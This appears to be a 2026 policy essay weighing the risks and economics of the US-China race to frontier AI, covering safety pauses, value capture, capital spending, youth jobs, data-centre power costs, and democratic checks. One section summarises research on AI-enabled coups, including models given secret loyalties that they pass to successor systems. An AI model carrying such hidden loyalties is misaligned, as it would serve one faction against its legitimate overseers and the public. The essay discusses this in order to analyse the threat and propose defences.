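These decisions refute the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI's two training pauses took about 25 days in total, a small part of America's lead of four to eight months over China. The pauses posed a greater risk to OpenAI's position among American companies, since it had released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

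But both companies stopped after an incident or a worrying test result. A few weeks can be enough to fix a faulty test environment, but a flaw in how a model pursues its goals might take much longer to understand. The companies also decide for themselves when to restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and three weeks later METR and Redwood said they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. The accord that technology companies signed with the White House in September commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and does not address the speed of development, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

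### Does safety research need speed?

Advocates of racing reply that slowing down would also slow safety research, because researchers need strong models to study and to help with the work. Even if they do, they don't necessarily need those models sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Slower development would also delay AI systems that do safety research, but it would give them longer to work before the next generation arrived.

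The slow biology trials suggest that researchers need more than a few weeks to learn nearly everything useful about a model, so speed could do significant harm.

Much safety research also loses its value if a developer cannot stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range of capabilities the developer knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and tests show how close the system is to its limit. If competition forces the developer to continue whatever the results, it can learn from the tests that it is in danger but cannot respond by stopping.

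The advocates' better argument is that if others will build stronger models anyway, a careful company that stops may be unable to study the systems that matter most. This argument, which is part of Anthropic's reasoning, supports staying close to the frontier but not advancing it faster. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can do the first without the second. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to more secure systems.

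### Would a careful leader make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead allows caution, but this assumes that the leader would be more careful than its rival. Rendall and colleagues find little concern in the Trump administration about whether superintelligence would be aligned, while Chinese regulators have officially warned about loss of control. These warnings make it harder to assume that an American victory would be safer, though they do not prove that Chinese laboratories are careful.

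Using the United States' lead over China for safety would also require its leading companies to slow down together. A company that is months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of an American rival cannot use the national lead for safety without losing its own. Anthropic promises to delay only if either all its close competitors, including OpenAI, have strong safeguards or none of them will soon have a comparable model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a model in which removing the commercial contest between companies eliminates over 90 percent of the extra risk of catastrophe that racing creates.

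Finally, being first has to reduce the danger from whoever comes second. If a careful country builds a safe superintelligence and a careless one builds an unsafe system six months later, the first country has gained only six months, unless it can use them to prepare defences or stop its rival. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would accept American terms or that the United States could disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan works best if the first superintelligence can prevent every later one from doing harm, but Katzke and Futerman expect builders to have the least time to learn to control a system that powerful.

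## Does leading in AI development make a country richer?

A country can gain from AI by making it or by using it. Making AI brings profits to developers and their suppliers, wages to their staff, and taxes on both. This income already includes what foreigners pay for exports. Using AI brings lower costs, better products and perhaps new medicines to whoever adopts it, wherever the developer is based. Leading in development therefore makes a country much richer only if AI's makers keep a large part of the value, or if making AI first also helps the country use it.

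### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that the rest went to everyone else. The estimate appears in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his working paper.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 7 percent of the value of an innovation in the first year. Their share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as patents expired, competitors copied the product and better products appeared. With future gains discounted at 10 percent a year, these estimates give an overall share of 2.3 percent, close to his result. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators capture a tiny fraction of the value.

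The 2.2 percent figure counts only profits above the normal return on investment. It leaves out wages and ordinary profits, but much of that income is not a net gain to the country, because the engineers and investors would have earned something elsewhere.

An example with invented numbers shows how the makers' share determines whether a country gains more from making AI or from using it. Suppose AI creates value worth 1,000 a year worldwide, and one country makes all the AI and accounts for 30 percent of its use. If makers keep 2.2 percent of the value and users get the rest, the country gets 22 from making AI and 293 from using it. Raising its share of the world's use from 30 to 33 percent would add another 29, more than it gets from making AI. But if makers keep 30 percent, the country gets 300 from making AI and 210 from using it.

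Nordhaus's figure is an average across industries that differ widely. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large share of the value they create, while weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public, keep very little. Nordhaus saw signs that computer and software firms kept even less than the average because imitators followed them so quickly. Their stock market value had risen by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have been justified if they could keep 90 percent of the value they created, but his own estimates justified a rise of only $400 billion. Investors in AI developers could also be overestimating how much value these companies will keep, unless AI companies turn out to be more like drug companies.

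### How the United States overtook its rivals

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known historical argument for prioritizing the adoption of technology over its invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals did, even when others had invented them. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has so many uses that it changes most industries. Ding thinks the speed at which it spreads depends above all on education and training that give many engineers the skills to apply it, and much less on a small group of brilliant inventors.

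In his account of the late nineteenth century, Germany had the star scientists and dominated the chemical industry, one of the most advanced of its time. But American manufacturers in one industry after another adopted machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that one part could replace another. They also applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did. The United States, not Germany, replaced Britain as the most productive large economy.

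*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply. The reviewers mostly praise the book's history but question how far it can guide policy. Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the gains take decades to arrive, which is longer than politicians plan for. The delay also weakens the case for racing. If AI takes ten years to spread through an economy, a six-month lead in models is a twentieth of that time, and a country could easily lose it through slow adoption.

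Ding thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s because it led in consumer electronics but was slow to spread computers through the rest of its economy. David Kang doubts this and thinks Japan had too few people. Ding replies that Japan came close anyway, with total output at 71 percent of the American level and output per person at about 85 percent. China's total output is now around 65 percent of the American level.

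A country that makes a technology cannot count on being quicker to use it. Japan led in electronics but did not computerise rapidly. Developing AI could still help the United States use it, because American companies may learn about new models sooner than foreign ones, and engineers who leave AI developers take their skills to other firms.

Ding's book concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has more people with computing skills throughout its economy. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead, citing China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots and the more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither number measures what AI adds to economic output, since many robots use little AI and a downloaded model may never be used.

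Public opinion may slow adoption in the United States. Just Security reports that only 17 percent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years, while up to 83 percent of people in China view it favourably. A government that wants the gains from AI might therefore do more good by making it trustworthy and teaching people to use it than by developing the next model sooner.

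### Why AI might reward its makers more

History could mislead here because AI, unlike the steam engine, might help build better versions of itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. If AI could do whole jobs with little help, buyers would need fewer skills to benefit from it, and the main advantage Ding sees for those who use technology well would shrink.

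Advantages of scale could also let AI makers keep more of the value. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. Five more years at that rate would make training about 80 times as expensive, and the few companies that could still afford it might charge high prices. The leaders could also learn from their customers. Google's search engine improved as people used it, which attracted more users and improved it further. AI that writes software might improve in the same way.

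Developers could also restrict access to their models. Anthropic has already limited its best cyber model to chosen partners. A developer with a large enough lead could even stop selling its best model and use it to design and patent drugs, since innovators in that industry keep much more of the value they create. A government could demand political concessions in return for access. Presidente (2025), in *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid*, warns that superintelligent AI would give those who control it enormous geopolitical leverage.

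Automated research would strengthen all these advantages, because followers might no longer keep within a few months of the leader. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could in principle bring a lasting economic lead, but they expect diminishing returns to prevent it.

As long as capable open-weight models arrive within months of the leading ones, they limit what the leaders can charge. In spring 2026, a million tokens of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model. Many customers pay more for the better model, but they would pay much less if the cheap one were good enough. The economic case for racing therefore depends on the same uncertain premise as the military one, that the leader can pull far ahead and stay there.

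### The case for coming second

In 2025, the economist Luis Garicano and the investor Jesús Saa-Requejo argued that Europe should let others pay to develop the most advanced AI and seek a second-mover advantage, the benefit a country gets from waiting until others have made the expensive discoveries and mistakes. They extended the argument in May 2026.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe AI developers as squeezed between their customers and their suppliers. A company can switch from one language model to another with a small change to its software and keep its own data, unlike Facebook users, who cannot easily leave because their friends are there. Developers therefore compete on price, and they have to put their earnings into the next model because any developer that stops will soon fall behind.

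The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed rescuing, because it had spent the revenue from its invention trying to stay ahead of competitors. British patients still benefited from the scanner, as did patients in countries that had spent nothing on inventing it.

Suppliers are in a much stronger position than developers. AI chips used 9 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre production capacity in 2025 and are forecast to use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have booked that capacity under multi-year contracts, which newcomers cannot quickly match. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports a record margin of 72 percent for Samsung, which makes memory chips in South Korea. A country can therefore lead in AI models while much of its developers' income goes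 to foreign suppliers, though Nvidia is American.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that organisations buying AI are seldom held back by the quality of the model. A tax office can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must justify each decision in law and handle the appeals. The benefits of new technology can also arrive slowly. From 2009 the US federal government spent $27 billion on helping hospitals digitise patient records. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half the working day on those records and about a quarter with patients.

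In *The smart second mover*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe to adopt AI quickly and keep the market for models competitive. They propose lighter rules for companies that use AI, shared industrial and medical data, tax relief for adopting AI, and a legal right to move data between providers. They admit that the plan needs politicians to give up on reaching the frontier and regulators to tolerate trial and error, both of which are difficult for Europe.

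A larger gap in Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument is that a follower needs someone to follow and permission to buy or copy the results. In a note to their sequel, *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, they concede that "all of this changes" if one firm achieves AGI and the industry becomes concentrated. Their case is strong when several companies sell similar models, as they do in 2026, but it does not apply if an intelligence explosion ends that competition. For the United States, the argument implies only that American firms could still get most of the gains from using AI if China overtook the country by a few months. It does not imply that the United States should abandon a profitable industry.

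### What AI has earned so far

AI developers' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first. It also forecast its first operating profit, of about $559 million, or about 5 percent of revenue, but expected to make losses again later in the year.

More recent reports give annualised revenue, which scales a recent period's income up to a full year. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, up from the more than $40 billion reported in August. These figures are uncertain and exclude costs, but they show that customers think AI is worth paying for.

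Adoption is growing more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The survey counts a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has used AI to reorganise its whole back office.

Many large companies have adopted AI without reporting any effect on their profits. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents across the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Agents may achieve little, competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers, or the gains may not have arrived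 yet. In the second case, national income would rise even without higher profits.

Even in programming, where AI is most advanced, much of the extra work has not reached users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and find people who want the product. A company whose programmers write code twice as fast will gain little if these other steps take as long as before.

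AI's estimated effects on whole economies are small so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and found that more than 80 percent of firms saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His upper estimate is probably too low, because he relied on studies of early chatbots and agents can now do far more. But the 2026 surveys show no sign of the tenfold acceleration in growth that some forecasters expect.

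### The bill

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that, after their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The total covers data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets, including some unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

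Spending plans have kept growing. Fortune (2026) reports that in April Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its forecast for the year to between $180 billion and $190 billion and predicted a significant increase in 2027. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Alphabet added another $15 billion in July, and cites Wall Street forecasts of more than $1 trillion for the four companies in 2027. Some of the increase covers higher prices rather than more computing power, with Microsoft attributing $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory.

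Private investment in the United States, including housing, comes to roughly $5.5 trillion a year. If the four companies spent all $725 billion at home, they would account for about 13 percent of it, but the true share is lower because they also build abroad. Investment on this scale raises economic growth while it lasts, but the effect is smaller than the full amount spent because national accounts subtract imported chips and servers.

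If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a return of 8 percent, the $725 billion of spending must bring in roughly $180 billion in the first year, after paying for electricity and staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported annualised revenues total about $135 billion. This comparison may overstate the shortfall, because the four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But it may understate the shortfall, because the two developers have heavy costs of their own and pay much of their revenue to the same cloud companies for computing power.

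If demand is lower than expected, shareholders will lose money first. They include ordinary savers, since the companies make up a large part of most American pension and index funds. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 percent in July after it announced its higher spending, even though it had just reported a record quarterly profit of $112.1 billion.

Lenders are also taking on more of the risk. S&P Global (2026) found in March that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was growing faster than revenue and pushing them to borrow. In July the rating agency Moody's warned that the spending could threaten the credit quality of the large cloud companies, and of the smaller Oracle and CoreWeave. Google's cloud business had a $462 billion backlog of signed orders in April, but that revenue depends on its customers being able to pay. If the investments failed, taxpayers would share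 the loss if a government rescued a lender or had offered generous tax breaks, and electricity customers could pay for power lines that nobody needed.

If AI investment crashed, the country would keep the buildings and the power supply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, companies used the abandoned fibre-optic cables for many years. AI chips lose their value much sooner than cables, because each new generation does more work with the same amount of electricity.

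Even if AI spending pays for itself, the country gives up whatever else the money would have funded. The companies might have bought back shares, leaving investors to put the money into other businesses, and builders and electricians might have worked on houses or factories. If those uses would have returned 7 percent a year, $725 billion would have added about $50 billion a year to national income. AI spending has to add more than that for the country to come out ahead. This estimate slightly overstates what the country gives up, since some of the money comes from foreign investors who might not otherwise have invested it in the United States.

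Racing makes AI development more expensive because companies rush to buy equipment when demand is high. A country that spread the same investment over more years might pay less for memory chips and learn from early projects what customers value, but it would wait longer for the benefits.

### Build, buy or adapt

Most countries cannot lead in AI whatever they spend. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that even Meta and xAI, with almost unlimited money, struggle to keep up with the best American developers. But staying close behind costs far less. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and Chinese models were still only months behind. (The Chinese figure excludes state money, so the real difference is smaller.)

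Buying access to foreign models is the cheapest way to start. The buying country can switch suppliers as prices and quality change, unless it is locked in to one of them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want European hospitals, schools and tax offices to buy only tools whose underlying model they can replace without losing data or retraining staff. The country still depends on a foreign company or government that could raise prices or cut off access.

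Adapting an open-weight model removes much of that risk, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already has. Local firms can train it on their own language, laws and industrial data. The model still needs computing power, so a country that runs its copy in an American company's data centre depends on that company instead. The country also has to check the model for hidden flaws and rely on someone else to publish a better one.

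The main reason to consider building a model is that access to future releases could be restricted. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that Europe and other middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. This would protect them if the leading countries restricted access or one company captured the market. A reader of their newsletter, Silicon Continent, objected that if models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe should not pay to build one. Garicano and Saa-Requejo replied that they do not want to compete at the frontier.

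Such a model would be a poor way to make money and is better judged as insurance. Its value depends on how likely the United States and China are to stop publishing or selling good models. While both countries still offer them, a small joint project that keeps a team of engineers in practice and some computing power available may be enough. Presidente considers a more ambitious joint venture, under European control, that would compete with the largest American companies. It would offer more protection if superintelligence gave its owners great leverage, but it would have to overcome the same shortages of chips, money and talent that keep Europe from building frontier models.

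Whichever model a country chooses, it needs companies that know how to use AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest letting large technology firms pay part of a new digital tax by investing in joint ventures with European partners. China took a similar approach with cars from 1994, requiring foreign manufacturers to share ownership of their Chinese factories with local firms. Many of those partners were content to collect the profits and never learned to design good cars, but workers and suppliers took what they had learned to other companies. In 2001 Chinese models had 65 percent more faults than those from the joint ventures, and by 2014 the gap had fallen to 33 percent. Independent firms such as BYD later used the same network of suppliers to build electric cars.

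Ukraine built a drone industry quickly by guaranteeing demand, giving small grants to new firms and letting military units choose which drones to buy. It had seven drone manufacturers before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022 and more than 500 by 2025. A ministry could let hospitals and tax offices choose their own AI tools in the same way, though progress would be slower because a hospital has less reason than an army at war to drop a bad supplier. The ministry would not need a frontier model to begin.

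## What does the race do to society at home?

A country can grow richer from AI while many of its people lose out. The gains go first to the owners of AI companies and their suppliers, to workers whose skills AI makes more valuable, and to customers who get better or cheaper services. The losers may include young people looking for office jobs and households that share a power grid with new data centres. AI would cause some of these losses even if it were developed slowly, so they count against racing only to the extent that haste makes them worse.

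### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

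Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other occupations grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same calculation, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

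Companies mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The declines appear mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because the two groups of occupations differ in many other ways. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper based on government records, also finds that hiring of young workers fell more in industries exposed to AI. The fall began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which raises doubts about whether AI caused it, since few companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT by then.

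### The rival explanation: remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suspect that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so they are worth less to a company whose staff work from home. The jobs that people can do at home are also largely the jobs exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by suitability for remote work and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

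Researchers studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated each effect separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. Firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors. The timing is consistent with an effect of remote work too. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

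Federal Reserve research described by Fortune (2026) similarly traces the whole rise in relative youth unemployment to fields where remote work is possible. Most of those fields are also exposed to AI, which weakens the evidence that remote work, rather than AI, caused the rise.

Lambert and Schindler measure the mix of junior and senior hires, which can change because companies hire more senior people. Their data end in 2025, so they don't cover the effects of the stronger AI agents of 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work. They add that remote work would not naturally explain why the declines occur mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Remote work may well explain much of the early decline, but it explains the widening of the gap since 2025 less easily, unless its effects on hiring take years to build up.

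### Have graduates become unemployed?

If companies had stopped hiring beginners and the beginners had found nothing else, unemployment among new graduates should have jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a jump in the government's monthly household survey. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June to August 2026 with those in the previous four summers, and with older graduates and young people without degrees. Unemployment did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

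This result is compatible with the 19 percent gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data. The survey rules out a large wave of graduate unemployment by August 2026, but doesn't show whether graduates found the jobs they had trained for. The comparison also leaves out anyone who stayed at university because the job market looked bad.

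A study of more than 21,000 American firms, described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is more encouraging. The financial company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs found that at the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. But a company that is already growing has more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire, so its AI may not have created the jobs.

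None of these studies separates the effects of AI from the effects of racing. Speed would matter because employers need time to shrink an occupation without dismissing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an occupation has 100,000 workers, about 4,000 leave each year, and AI eventually removes the need for 20,000 of them. If the change takes ten years, 40,000 people leave and employers can still hire 20,000 beginners. If it takes five years, employers can avoid dismissals only by hiring no beginners. If it takes two, only 8,000 leave and employers dismiss another 12,000. A faster change could therefore put thousands of established workers out of their jobs, when a slower one would only have led some young people to choose a different career.

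### Electricity and household bills

Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, up from 1.9 percent in 2018, according to a 2024 estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The centres cluster in a few regions, so the local effect can be much larger.

The clearest measured effect on costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the second auction without data centres and found that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million inhabitants, though businesses pay a large part of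 it. Some of the extra cost came from data centres that companies expected to build but had not yet built.

More demand for electricity does not always raise bills, because power lines and power stations cost much the same however much electricity flows through them, and a new customer can reduce everyone else's share of that cost. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states with faster growth in demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Data centres can have this effect where the grid has spare capacity, but elsewhere households compete with them for power until someone builds more.

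The speed of the race affects electricity prices because developers can build data centres faster than utilities can add power stations and transmission lines. A slower buildup would eventually need almost as much electricity, but it would give suppliers time to respond before scarcity pushed up prices.

### The Texas pause

Texas had welcomed data centres, but on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all those seeking to join the state's grid, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. Companies had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, and use of power and water. The state's utility regulator had already asked 377 data-centre firms about power and water, and only 28 had answered, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

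The requests to connect to the Texas grid had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres, while the state's record demand was 91 gigawatts. Casper (2026) gives both figures in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Much of the requested demand will never exist. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, conditionally put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study of large users. Even the top category would equal nearly three-quarters of the record demand. Planners may build power lines that other customers have to pay for if they overestimate how much of the demand is real, or leave the state short of electricity if they underestimate it.

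ERCOT responded to Abbott's order the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that the order could delay about 300 large data centres. Projects with their own power supply and projects outside ERCOT's territory were exempt. A second order in September stopped environmental permits for data centres. The permits resumed in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid approvals had ended.

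Texas regulators are also considering a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them, plus a minimum charge based on their contracted peak demand. This would protect households from much of the cost of a failed project, but not from higher electricity prices if the project succeeded and power was scarce.

### What a delay would cost

Some of AI's benefits are well documented. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and finding just one by experiment can take months or years. Two of AlphaFold's developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

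The evidence from public services is weaker. In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's AI assistant, and the officials estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that saving time in this way made staff more productive.

A slower race to AGI would hardly have delayed the first two benefits, since both came from systems built for one kind of task. Hospitals could also get much more from such systems without a better general model. The case against delay therefore depends mainly on benefits that AI has not yet brought. If Amodei is right that powerful AI could make biology advance ten times as fast, a two-year delay would postpone two decades' worth of discoveries at today's pace, and people who died during the delay would never benefit from them.

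Whether a delay is worth the lives lost while waiting depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that powerful AI would save 5 million lives a year worldwide, so a two-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people. To offset those 10 million deaths, the delay would have to make a catastrophe that kills 100 million people 10 percentage points less likely. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a reduction of about an eighth of a percentage point would be enough. A small gain in safety can therefore justify the delay to someone who takes extinction seriously, but someone who expects only smaller accidents needs much better evidence that waiting would help.

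### Power over one's own country

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory in the race could end democracy at home, even if it kept a dictatorship from dominating the world, as advocates of racing want. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, the people who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in their own country. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of those people, who might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment.

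They think a race makes this worse because the winner would have built the system quickly, in secret and without public input. They want a superintelligent system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers can refuse an illegal order. This would be hard to design because the system would have to refuse to help with a coup but still let legitimate operators correct it or switch it off. It would also have to tell legitimate operators from coup plotters when each side claimed to be the lawful government.

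The argument holds even if AI is less powerful than Katzke and Futerman assume. A group could use AI to seize power at home even if the same AI could not disarm China, because Congress, the courts and voters cannot threaten nuclear retaliation as China can.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, studied how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Aschenbrenner, they worry that AI would free rulers from needing soldiers who might disobey. That need has stopped coups before: in August 1991 Soviet troops failed to storm the Russian parliament and a coup in Moscow collapsed. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

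- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- A developer could give its models a secret loyalty to one person. If the models then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, even into military systems.
- A few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks and win over the people they needed.

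None of this requires AI to disobey anyone, so solving the technical problem of controlling AI would not prevent it. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities.

### Can existing checks hold?

The main reply is that the United States already divides power. Katzke and Futerman quote the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, which trusts the founders' division of authority among the legislature, the executive and the courts. States also have their own powers, which Texas used to delay data centres while the president was promising never to stifle AI. Several companies also have models of similar strength, so anyone who misused one would face opponents with comparable models.

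These checks look strong against today's AI, which still needs many people to run it and many companies to supply it. They would be weaker after an intelligence explosion, which could put one developer far ahead before any court had heard a case. They also depend on outsiders knowing what the strongest systems can do, and a race encourages secrecy.

Racing could directly remove some of the checks. A single Manhattan Project for AGI would put the best researchers, chips and models under one command. That might help the country beat China, but it would end the competition that protects the country from its own developers. Keeping several rival companies is also risky, because competition is a large part of why they cut corners on safety. A government could reduce both dangers by keeping the companies separate and holding them all to the same safety rules.

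### Speed or safety in opinion polls

Many Americans are uneasy about AI, especially the young. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Fortune (2026), 81 percent of Generation Z respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In a Gallup survey of 1,500 young Americans, enthusiasm for AI fell from 36 to 27 percent in a year. Neither finding shows whether people would accept a slower pace if China might take the lead.

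Gallup came closer to that question in a survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project. It asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many wanted both the lead and the rules. But the survey question did not mention China, and the mention of "data security" may have attracted people who worry more about their personal details than about superintelligence.

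In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, polled American voters with a question that named China. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The first option was easy to like because it assumed that Washington could restrain China as well as American companies. Neither poll included a question about what people would want if American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not.

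## Do the developers' interests match the nation's?

Private companies build America's frontier models, so a government that wants to win the race has to help those companies, or at least stay out of their way. The nation benefits from this only if what is good for the companies is also good for everyone else.

### What the companies and the country share

A country with capable AI companies has experts to consult, suppliers that a hostile government cannot order to stop selling, and well-paid workers who pay tax. Taxes on the companies' profits are still small. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the $559 million operating profit that Anthropic forecast for the second quarter of 2026 would bring in about $117 million in tax, or less if the company deducted earlier losses.

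The armed forces need AI, and the developers want to supply it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as a sign that the government wants AI for military use. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks security agencies were using Claude for. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.) But $200 million is less than 2 percent of the revenue Anthropic expected in a single quarter, so the company could afford to turn down a defence contract if it disliked the terms.

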